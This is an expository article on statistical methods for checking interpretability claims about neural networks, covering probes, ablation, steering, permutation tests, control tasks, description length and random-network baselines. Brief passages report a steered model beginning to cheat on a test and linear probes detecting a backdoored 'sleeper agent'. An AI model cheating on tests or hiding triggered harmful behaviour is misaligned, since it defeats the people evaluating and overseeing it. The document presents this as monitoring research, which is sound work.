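# Statistical methods for testing claims about what neural networks represent

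## What do probing and intervention experiments claim, and how can the claims be false?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. Nobody writes the network's intermediate steps, so nobody knows them in advance. Interpretability is the field that tries to discover them. Many of its findings have the form "this network represents X", where X might be the sentiment of a sentence, the position of a city on the map, or whether a statement is true.

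Researchers use two kinds of experiment to support the claim that a neural network represents some property X. In a probing experiment, they train a small classifier to predict X from the numbers inside the network. In an intervention experiment, they change those numbers and observe how the output changes. Either kind can give an impressive result even when the network does not represent X. Most of the statistical methods for catching this come from older sciences, where researchers had already made the same mistakes.

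### Probes and interventions

A network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each position in the input. In a language model, a position is a word or piece of a word. An activation usually contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers propose that a particular vector in the same space, called a direction, represents a concept.

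A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations while the network stays frozen. For example, a researcher might run a thousand film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, through a language model, record the activation h at one layer for every review, and fit a linear probe. The probe computes a score, w · h + b, where w and b are learned in training, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability that the review is positive. If h had only three components, with w = (2, −1, 0), b = 0 and h = (1.2, 0.4, −0.7), the score would be 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, and the probability would be 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

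The same numbers serve for interventions. Ablation removes a direction, here by subtracting the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w = (0.4, 0.8, −0.7)

The new score is zero, so this probe can no longer classify the review. The network continues computing from h′, and the researcher checks whether the network's output gets worse. Steering instead adds a multiple of a direction to h. Adding w itself changes h to (3.2, −0.6, −0.7) and raises the score to 7. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* summarises an experiment in which researchers raised the activations that made up the concept of desperation while the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a test, and the model began to cheat.

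Activation patching replaces activations in one run with activations from another. When a hypothesis predicts how the output should change after the swap, researchers call the patch an interchange intervention. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a task. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers can instead study the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a few active features out of many thousands. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises heavy use of features. Training does not tie a feature to a human concept, so a feature's label, such as "Texas", is someone's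 interpretation of when the feature becomes active.

Interventions can test such labels. ht0324's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "Texas" became active as the model went from "Dallas" to the state capital, "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

### Five claims, from weak to strong

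"The network represents sentiment" can mean at least five things, and each calls for its own experiment.

| Claim | Experiment that addresses it |
|---|---|
| A classifier can decode sentiment from the activations | A probe, with its score on new reviews compared with chance |
| Training put the information there | The same probe on a copy of the network with random weights |
| The network uses the information | Ablation or patching, with the change in output measured |
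| The effect is specific to sentiment | The same intervention with control directions, and a check on unrelated behaviours |
| No other explanation fits | A search for rival explanations that pass the same tests |

Even the first claim needs a baseline for comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks how to interpret a probe with 87.8% accuracy. If 85% of the examples have the same label, a classifier that ignores the activations and always guesses that label is 85% accurate. A probe can also recover a good deal of information from a network with random weights, because its activations still carry information about the input. This is why the second claim is separate from the first.

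A network may not use a property even if a probe can predict that property from its activations. Belinkov describes a test by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built training sets in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help the network with its task. Probes still learned to predict it from the activations.

That hardly matters for some purposes, such as monitoring. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues probed a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off harmful behaviour. A simple linear detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 50% is chance.) Such a monitor only has to detect that the model is about to misbehave, not explain how.

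Testing a claim that a network uses some information requires an intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses some requests. If the activations at one layer predict refusal accurately, that layer may drive the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. Prediction alone cannot separate these cases. If researchers change the activations at the layer and the refusal rate changes, they have shown that the intervention has an effect on the prompts they tried, but not that it would on new ones. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that the network may still use the information and have a redundant pathway that makes up for the loss.

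An intervention can also change the target behaviour without being specific to it, because a large change to almost any part of a network may disturb the output. Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score, which is the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total size of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If an ablation aimed at sentiment lowers a model's performance by 20 points on sentiment, 15 on topic and 5 on grammar, the score is 20/40, or 0.5, meaning that half of the measured damage fell on the control behaviours. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports an interchange intervention on the language model Qwen3-8B that had an effect clearly distinguishable from zero but missed the paper's specificity threshold by one to two orders of magnitude.

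The last claim is the hardest to support, and the word "the" is often enough to make it, as in "*the* circuit" or "*the* refusal direction". A direction that turns refusal on and off is one way to control the behaviour, but Barez and colleagues point out that other directions, or curved structures that no single direction captures, may matter just as much and remain undiscovered.

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by a related scheme, Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on a higher one. Probing is on the association rung, while ablation, patching and steering are on the intervention rung. Counterfactual claims concern single cases, such as whether a particular prompt that got a harmful answer would have been refused if the activation had been different. Uniqueness is a further problem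 on every rung, since several explanations may fit the evidence.

### Chance, error and size

Suppose the film-review probe correctly classifies 116 (58%) of 200 new reviews, half of which are positive. The *null hypothesis* is that the effect is absent, which here means that the probe does no better than tossing a coin for each review. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For 116 or more heads in 200 tosses, it is about 0.014. Many researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The calculation assumes that the probe is guessing, so 0.014 is not the probability that it is guessing. The calculation also assumes that the 200 reviews are independent of one another.

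The *effect size* here is the probe's accuracy minus chance, which is 8 percentage points. A *confidence interval* shows how precise that estimate is. The 95% interval for the probe's accuracy runs from about 51% to 65%, so the probe is probably better than chance, but perhaps only slightly. Intervals built this way cover the true value in about 95% of repeated studies.

A *false positive* is a finding of an effect that does not exist. When the null hypothesis is true, a test with a threshold of 0.05 produces a false positive at most 5% of the time. A *false negative* is a failure to find an effect that does exist, and *power* is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size. If the probe's true accuracy is 58%, a test on 200 reviews reaches significance roughly 70% of the time. A test on 50 reviews does so only about 24% of the time, so a nonsignificant result from 50 reviews is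 very weak evidence that there is no effect.

In a large sample, by contrast, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. A probe that gets 51% of 20,000 reviews right has a p-value of about 0.002, far lower than the first result's, but few people would care about an effect that small. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people interpret such numbers, cites the American Statistical Association's 2016 warning that statistical significance is not the same as practical or scientific importance. According to the review, people who see confidence intervals make fewer flat statements that an effect does or does not exist, but many still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016)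 is a guide to these common mistakes.

### The dead salmon

A single test at a threshold of 0.05 carries a modest risk of a false positive, but running thousands of tests carries a much larger one. The best-known demonstration is *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers put a dead 18-inch salmon in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling.

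In a fuller account later published in a journal, Bennett, Baird and colleagues describe 12 blocks of four photographs, with 12 seconds of rest after each block. (The 2009 poster lists 15 photographs.) For every voxel, they tested whether the signal differed between the photographs and rest. They used a threshold of 0.001, which looks strict, and counted only groups of at least three voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

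If no voxel responds to anything, 8,064 tests at a threshold of 0.001 yield about eight false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would exceed 99.9%. But neighbouring voxels share noise, and the standard processing blurs them together, so false positives tend to appear in clumps that look like active regions. When Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

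Neuroscientists' software already included those corrections. Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant papers in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used them, compared with 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session. They suspected that the rest did not want to lose statistical power, since a correction removes some true effects along with the false ones. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and a Scientific American blogger, in *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, credited it with changing how the field thinks about the problem.

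BERT, a small and much-studied language model, has 12 layers with 768 numbers per position, or 9,216 coordinates. If we test each one for a correlation with sentiment at a threshold of 0.05, we should expect to find about 460 "sentiment neurons" by chance, even if none of them is related to sentiment.

### Four ways to be wrong

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. They demonstrate one by finding signs of sentiment in a BERT model with random weights. They also argue that the original salmon result was an easy case because a statistical correction removed it. Interpretability claims can fail in four ways, and the salmon result illustrates only one of them.

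To keep the four apart they treat an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain activation had a certain value. The quality of an explanation e is its average error, or risk:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. Before using the formula, researchers have to settle which questions count, which explanations they will admit and how they measure error.

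*Estimation error* arises because researchers have limited data and make arbitrary choices, so a different random seed, data set or setting would have produced a different explanation. It includes errors from failing to correct for multiple tests, as in the fMRI study that found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. Standard statistical practice deals with estimation error.

*Misspecification* means that even the best admissible explanation has a high risk. Suppose activations fall into four equally common clusters at the corners of a square, with positive reviews at one pair of opposite corners and negative reviews at the other pair. A linear probe divides the square with a straight line, which can classify at most three corners correctly, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75% even though the corner determines the label. Collecting more reviews would only make the estimate of that accuracy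 more precise, so the researcher needs a different kind of probe.

In *non-identifiability*, several incompatible explanations share the lowest risk. For example, if two components each carry enough information to produce the right answer, a circuit through either one reproduces the network's output. Méloux and colleagues consider this the deepest of the four problems because collecting more of the same data does not help. Researchers have to ask new kinds of question, usually through more targeted interventions, or narrow the set of explanations they admit. Otherwise they should report all the explanations that fit, not just the one their method happened to return.

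The fourth failure is a *mismatch between the measurement and the claim*. For example, a researcher might measure how well a probe decodes sentiment and report that the network computes sentiment. That conclusion does not follow, even if the sample is large, the corrections are sound and the result is easy to replicate.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They call the count a pilot, and it depends on how verbs are interpreted. The annotators ranked words such as "encodes" and "mediates" by the causal meaning they can carry, but some authors use those words out of habit. An author who writes that a layer encodes sentiment may mean only that a probe can find sentiment there.

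## Is a probe's accuracy better than chance?

Even the weakest claim, that a classifier can decode a property from a network's activations, needs more evidence than high accuracy. A probe has hundreds or thousands of adjustable weights, so it can score highly even when the activations have nothing to do with the property.

### Fitting random labels

Three points on a plane, not all on one line, can be labelled positive or negative in eight ways. For each labelling, some straight line has all the positives on one side and all the negatives on the other. Four points can be labelled in 16 ways, and a straight line can separate the positives from the negatives in at most 14 of them.

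Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. Suppose n points lie in general position in d dimensions, which in the plane means that no three are on a line. The number of labellings that a linear classifier can reproduce is then

2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d)]

For four points in the plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. When n is at most d + 1, the total is 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling. When n = 2(d + 1), it is exactly half of the possible labellings.

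Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on 1,000 examples, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe can fit any labels, even ones chosen by coin toss, on up to 4,097 such examples if their activations are in general position. It can therefore reach 100% accuracy on the training examples whatever the network represents. This guarantee can fail for real activations, for example if the same text appears twice with different labels. For BERT, with 768 numbers per position, the guarantee ends at 769 examples, but a linear probe can still fit half of all possible labellings of 1,538 examples.

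A probe can fit its training labels even when they are random, so researchers score it on held-out examples that were not used in training. A probe that has fitted a thousand coin tosses will predict only about half of the next thousand correctly. If researchers also use the held-out examples to choose the probe's settings, the score can overstate the probe's accuracy on new examples.

### Baselines

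With K possible labels, guessing uniformly at random is right 1/K of the time. When the labels are unbalanced, always guessing the most common label is right more often than that, so a probe's accuracy should be compared with this majority baseline instead.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, probed the language model GPT-2 for coreference, or whether two phrases refer to the same thing. A logistic regression probe was 81.2% accurate, less than three points above the 78.3% from always giving the more common answer (the majority baseline). Comparing the probe with uniform guessing, which is 50% accurate, would overstate the gain as 31 points. The two baselines can also differ widely when there are many labels. When the task was to name the type of a phrase, uniform guessing would have been right 3.3% of the time and the majority baseline 35.7%.

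Another option is a score that a probe cannot raise by always guessing the more common label. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, is 50% for a two-class classifier that always gives the same answer. AUROC is also 0.5 for such a classifier.

### Permutation tests

A probe can also beat the right baseline by luck. A permutation test measures how often that would happen under the null hypothesis that the labels are independent of the activations. The researcher computes the probe's score with the real labels, then shuffles the labels among the examples, retrains the probe and scores it again. Repeating the last three steps B times gives B scores from data in which any relation between labels and activations is accidental.

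If the null hypothesis is true, the real labelling is just one more shuffle. The B + 1 scores are then interchangeable, and the real one is equally likely to be in any place when we rank them from highest to lowest. Suppose b of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one. The probability of the real score ranking that high is at most

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 shuffled scores match or beat the real score, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p = 1/101, or about 0.0099, which is the smallest p-value 100 shuffles can give. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a single shuffled score that matches or beats the real one raises p to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the 0.05 threshold.

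Many programs leave out the 1s and report b/B. Phipson and Smyth, in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), point out that this understates the p-value by about 1/B and can make it exactly zero. A zero is especially harmful when researchers correct for multiple tests, because multiplying it by the number of tests still gives zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the 1s is exact when the random shuffles are all effectively different from one another and from the original order. Shuffling also assumes that any example could have had any other's label, which fails when examples come in related groups.

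A permutation test can produce a small p-value only if it uses enough shuffles. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict geographical facts from the activations for place names, and compared them with the average of ten probes trained on shuffled targets. For whether two countries share a border, the probe on the larger of two BERT models was 87% accurate, against 51% after shuffling. The difference is a useful measure of the size of the effect, but a permutation test with ten shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

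The researchers scored predictions of latitude and longitude by the proportional reduction in error, 1 − (error on real targets / error on shuffled targets). A probe on Word2Vec, an older system with one fixed vector per word, reduced the error for cities by two-thirds. Errors were lower than in the shuffled controls for every model, but they were typically 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, so the activations contained some geographic information but not enough to draw a useful map.

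### Why cross-validation breaks the coin-toss calculation

When examples are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train a probe on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. A binomial test of whether the total number of correct predictions is better than chance assumes that the predictions are independent. Cross-validation violates this assumption because each example helps train the probes that classify examples in the other parts.

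In an extreme case of this problem, a classifier ignores the activations and guesses the majority label in its training data. It is tested on ten positive and ten negative examples, leaving out one at a time. When the test example is positive, the training data contain nine positives and ten negatives, so the classifier guesses negative. When the test example is negative, it guesses positive. It therefore gets all 20 wrong every time, whereas coin tosses would do so about once in a million attempts. A permutation test handles this case correctly, because the classifier also scores zero on every shuffled data set, which gives p = 1.

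A binomial test can understate or overstate significance. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* describes 1,000 brain-imaging data sets with no effect in them. A binomial test that counted 15 test blocks rejected the null hypothesis in none of them, although a 5% threshold should have produced about 50 false positives. When the researchers tested every block ten times and counted all the repetitions, the test greatly overstated significance. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, a paper on software for such studies, warns against binomial tests on cross-validated accuracy and suggests permutation tests instead.

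Each shuffle then has to go through the whole procedure, including any choice of settings that uses the labels. *ADHD classification by a texture analysis of anatomical brain MRI data*, for instance, repeated the full ten-fold cross-validation on each of 100 shuffled data sets. The binomial test is still fine for one probe tested on one held-out set of independent, balanced examples, as with the 200 film reviews.

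### Control tasks

A small permutation p-value shows that the activations carry information about the labels, but it does not show how much of the accuracy comes from the probe learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem for part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. If the activations reveal which word is present, a probe can memorise words and their tags. The memorised tags also work on held-out sentences, because most of the words in them occurred in training.

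To measure this ability, they built a control task. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 tags at random, weighted by the tags' real frequencies, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. In an ordinary permutation test, a probe has no fixed tag for each word to memorise, because the shuffled labels differ from one occurrence of a word to the next.

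Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are some of Hewitt and Liang's results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

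A hidden layer lets a probe learn curved boundaries between classes. Here it added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and more than 21 on the control task, so the small gain on the real task may come from better memorisation. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity and lowered accuracy on real tags by almost nothing. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably help.

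There is no agreed threshold for adequate selectivity. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, reported 96% on real tags and 63% on control tags for the language model RoBERTa, and judged the 33-point difference to be in line with accepted probes. But they used 17 tags where Hewitt and Liang used 45, and a different network and data set, so the two figures are hard to compare. Belinkov adds that the design suits properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend it to properties of sentences. A film review, for example, normally appears only once, so the probe has no recurring item whose random label it could memorise.

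Control accuracy also seems to depend on the activations, not just the probe. When Hewitt and Liang moved the same linear probe from ELMo's first layer to its second, accuracy on real tags fell slightly, from 97.2% to 96.6%, but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4, so control accuracy fell by about six points. The probe was the same, so the difference must come from the activations, probably because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

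Li and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a copy that had random weights. They used two conventional probes and also prompting, in which they learned a series of vectors to put before the text and had the network itself produce the label. On the control task, prompting was 74.5% accurate with the trained network and 7.7% with the random one. For a probe with a hidden layer, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7%.

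Their two ways of judging a probe gave opposite results for prompting. It had the lowest selectivity on the trained network, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the random network it was only 13.1% accurate on the real tags, barely above the majority baseline of 12.6%, while the linear probe reached 38.8%. Prompting thus seemed to learn the least by itself, even though it was the least selective. Selectivity is best read as describing a probe and a set of activations together, because a low value may mean that the probe is too powerful or that the network makes words very easy to identify.

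### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that learns it. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

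H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before the activation is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly. But a probe assigns a probability to each tag, and its expected loss on new data (the average −log₂ of the probability it gives the correct tag) cannot be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, H(T) − H(T | R). The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, however complicated it is, so weakening a probe to make it more selective makes the estimate worse.

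For English, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and a probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23. A probe on fastText, which has one fixed vector per word, reduced it to 0.39, so BERT's use of context added only 0.16 bits of information. For Basque, the probe on BERT left more uncertainty than the probe on fastText, 0.36 bits compared with 0.29. If BERT's activations identify the word, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, they contain at least as much information about T as fastText's vectors do, so the probe on BERT must have failed to extract some of it.

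BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they also contain no less. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information English sentences carry about parts of speech, which reveals nothing about BERT.

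Pimentel and colleagues accept this. They propose replacing control tasks with control functions, which remove something from the activations, such as context, so that researchers can measure how much information is lost. Zhu and Rudzicz, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), find that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as the control is random, so the difference matters less than the dispute suggests.

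The objection is right about information, but few researchers use "represents" to mean only that the information is present. An encrypted film review contains all the information about its own sentiment, but nobody would say that the encrypted text represents sentiment, because the information takes too much work to extract. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend that probing research focus on ease of extraction, though they do not offer a measure of it.

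### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers such a measure. In its setup, Alice has a set of activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code can send that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and one with probability 0.95 takes about 0.07.

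Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the full cost has to include the cost of getting one to him. The *online code* does this without sending any weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed.
2. Alice sends a small first block of labels at the full price of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
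4. Alice uses that probe's probabilities to send the next, larger block.
5. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

Suppose there are 800 positive or negative labels, in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. The first block takes 100 bits. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.8, and later 0.9 and 0.95, the remaining blocks take about 32, 30 and 30 bits. The total is 192 bits, compared with 800 without a probe. If another set of labels is harder to learn, and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95, the total is 377 bits. The final probe is equally good in both cases, but the second set of labels needs nearly twice as many bits because the probe took more data to learn it.

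Voita and Titov also use a *variational code*, whose length includes the bits Alice uses to send the probe's weights. Weights that can be imprecise without making the predictions worse take few bits to send, so a simple rule has a short code.

The two codes agreed closely on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, and both revealed differences that accuracy had hidden. On ELMo's embedding layer, which comes before any context enters, a probe was 93.7% accurate on the real tags and 96.3% on the random control tags. Control tags can be easier to predict from this layer because the word alone determines its control tag, whereas the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. The online code length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the control tags. Across ten probe settings on this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times, and description length never did.

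Code length was steadier than accuracy for comparing layers. With one random seed, the probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second, at 97.48% and 97.31%, but another seed reversed the order. The code lengths for the two layers differed clearly, at about 96 and 115 kilobits in the main experiment. Still, a code length depends on the type of probe and the amount of data, and it is not a p-value. A researcher who reports a code length of 96 kilobits still needs a control to judge whether that is short.

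### Holding a nuisance variable fixed

An ordinary shuffle breaks every link between the labels and the activations, including links that do not interest the researcher. If long film reviews tend to be positive, a probe that detects only length will do better on the real labels than on any shuffled set. The small p-value will be correct, but it will not show that the probe detects sentiment. To control for length, the researcher can group the reviews by length and shuffle labels only within each group. Every group keeps its share of positive reviews, so a probe that detects only length should do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. This tests whether the activations predict sentiment beyond what length predicts. Narrower groups control length more tightly but leave less to shuffle, and a group whose labels are all the same contributes nothing to the test.

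Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used this kind of shuffle as a control. They had two language models reason in writing before answering a question. They then patched the activation from each position of the written reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if that run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes predicted these labels on new questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks for LLaMA 3.1 8B.

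However, activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations from different questions at the same position. If 60 of the 200 activations at position ten were labeled as recovering, 60 still were after the shuffle, but which 60 was random. Probes trained on the shuffled labels had a mean AUROC of only 0.552, so position alone explains little of the original score.

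A second control followed Hewitt and Liang's design more closely. Every position got one fixed random label, so a probe could succeed only if the activations carried information about their position in the reasoning. The AUROC was 0.615, which shows that they carry some.

Mehrafarin and Konstas correctly report the difference between 0.836 and 0.552 as a selectivity. Computing a p-value would require many such shuffles, with a new probe each time, and would also have to account for the strong correlation among activations from the same chain of reasoning. They did run a permutation test on whether probes transfer better between tasks that need the same type of reasoning. The mean AUROC was 0.710 for pairs of tasks of the same type and 0.654 for other pairs. They shuffled the reasoning types among the 25 tasks 100,000 times, and no shuffle gave as large a difference, so p = 1/100,001.

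### Comparing two probes

Many probing studies compare two scores, for example from two networks or two kinds of probe. When both probes classify the same test items, the items that both get right or both get wrong do not help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the others. If probe A alone is right on a items and probe B alone is right on c items, the statistic is

χ² = (a − c)² / (a + c)

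and values above 3.84 are significant at 0.05. Suppose A is 90% accurate on 1,000 items and B is 88% accurate. If A alone is right on 60 and B alone on 40, then χ² = 400/100 = 4, which is just significant. If the numbers are 110 and 90, the accuracies are the same but χ² = 400/200 = 2, which is not. The two accuracies are therefore not enough to tell whether the difference is significant.

The number of test items needed for 80% power follows from the same quantities. If δ is the true difference in accuracy and q is the share of items on which exactly one probe is right, then approximately

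n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − δ²))² / δ²

Detecting a two-point difference requires about 1,960 items with 10% disagreement and about 3,920 with 20%. Detecting a one-point difference requires roughly four times as many. In the example with 1,000 items and 10% disagreement, the power was only about 52%, so an exact repetition would have had only a slightly better than even chance of finding the effect.

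Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimated power by simulation. They repeatedly sampled test items from existing results, ran McNemar's test on each sample and counted how often it was significant. They did this for probes trained with several random seeds, because a single test compares only two trained probes and doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

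The number of test items needed varied widely. On a word-order task, 256 items were enough to distinguish BERT from a deliberately damaged copy; their accuracy differed by roughly 13 points. On classifying sentences as past or present tense, 1,024 items were too few to distinguish BERT from GloVe, which uses fixed word vectors, but 4,096 were enough. Even about 16,400 items were too few to distinguish a linear probe from one with a small hidden layer on the word-order task. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these two probes do not really differ on that task, but a small difference that takes more data to detect would give the same result.

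Zhu and colleagues also derive recommended training-set sizes from a theoretical bound, but these are much less trustworthy. The bound depends on how many different classifiers the probe can represent. A linear probe with D + 1 weights of 32 bits each has 2^(32(D+1)) possible settings, but they count only 2³² × (D + 1). With BERT's 768 dimensions, correcting the count multiplies the recommended size by about 350. The recommendations are also unstable. For BERT against GloVe, they ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million training examples, depending on which pilot sample was used to estimate the difference. A researcher planning a study would do better to simulate power for a range of plausible differences.

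## Did training create the structure, or was it already in the input?

A probe can beat chance on activations from an untrained network, as Li and colleagues' linear probe did on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. A permutation test would not rule out this result, because the labels and activations are related. But the relation comes from the text and the network's architecture, not from training.

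### Why random layers preserve information

A language model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token (a word or piece of a word), then passes these vectors through a series of layers. Even if the embeddings are random, each token has its own vector, which is the same every time the token occurs. A probe can therefore learn which tokens tend to be nouns.

A random layer does little to stop this. Suppose the layer multiplies the embedding x by a random square matrix W, and a probe with weights w gives the embedding a score of w · x. A random square matrix almost always has an inverse, so there are weights v = (Wᵀ)⁻¹w that recover the same score after the layer:

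v · (Wx) = w · x

For example, let W have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), with x = (3, 1) and w = (1, −1). The original score is w · x = 3 − 1 = 2. The layer changes x to Wx = (7, 4), and the weights v = (2, −3) give the same score, 14 − 12 = 2. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions and mix information between positions, which can lose some of the original signal. But the blocks in models such as GPT-2 add their output to their input, which helps preserve the embedding.

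The same thing happens with whole texts. If a researcher averages the token embeddings in a film review, a linear probe's score for the review is the average of fixed scores for its tokens. The probe can give "awful" a low score and "superb" a high one, and so classify many reviews correctly from how often each word appears.

### Choosing a null network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes testing a trained network against null networks built to lack whatever training is supposed to have created. The researcher repeats the whole analysis, including training the probe, on each null network, then computes a p-value with the permutation formula, using null networks in place of shuffled labels. How the null networks are built determines what a significant result means.

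| Null model | What the null model keeps | What a higher score for the real network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight random | Token identity and the architecture | Training contributed something |
| Trained embeddings, random blocks | What training stored about each token | The trained blocks added something |
| One random block, the rest trained | Everything outside that block | That block contributes |
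| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | Later training added something |
| Randomly rotated activations | All lengths and angles | The result depends on the network's own axes |

The difference between the first two null models matters because trained embeddings can already contain a lot of structure. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) detected 175 concepts, such as animals and professions, using only the signs (positive or negative) of the numbers in each token's vector. For Gemma 3-4B, the mean AUROC was 0.9996 on the embeddings, before any block had run, and 0.9989 after 26 blocks. So a network with random embeddings would be the wrong comparison for a claim that the blocks had computed these concepts.

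A random rotation is a useful null model for claims about individual neurons or coordinates, but not for an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match and get the same score. After a random rotation, two vectors θ degrees apart are expected to have matching signs on a fraction 1 − θ/180 of their coordinates, which is two-thirds at 60 degrees. Related tokens can therefore share many signs even if the network's original axes have no special meaning.

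### Three experiments with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three standard probing results, with 100 null networks for each.

The first example is sentiment in BERT. The researchers averaged each layer's activations over the text, trained linear probes on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, and scored them with ten-fold cross-validation. The probes did much better than chance at every layer. But when the researchers ran the same procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained network scored significantly higher than the copies, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the copies.

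For parts of speech, one probe per layer was trained on the activations for individual tokens in 500 sentences. Probes on the trained network were most accurate in the middle layers, as in earlier studies. They were significantly more accurate than probes on the random networks only in those layers, and the effects were much smaller than in a comparison with always guessing the most common tag.

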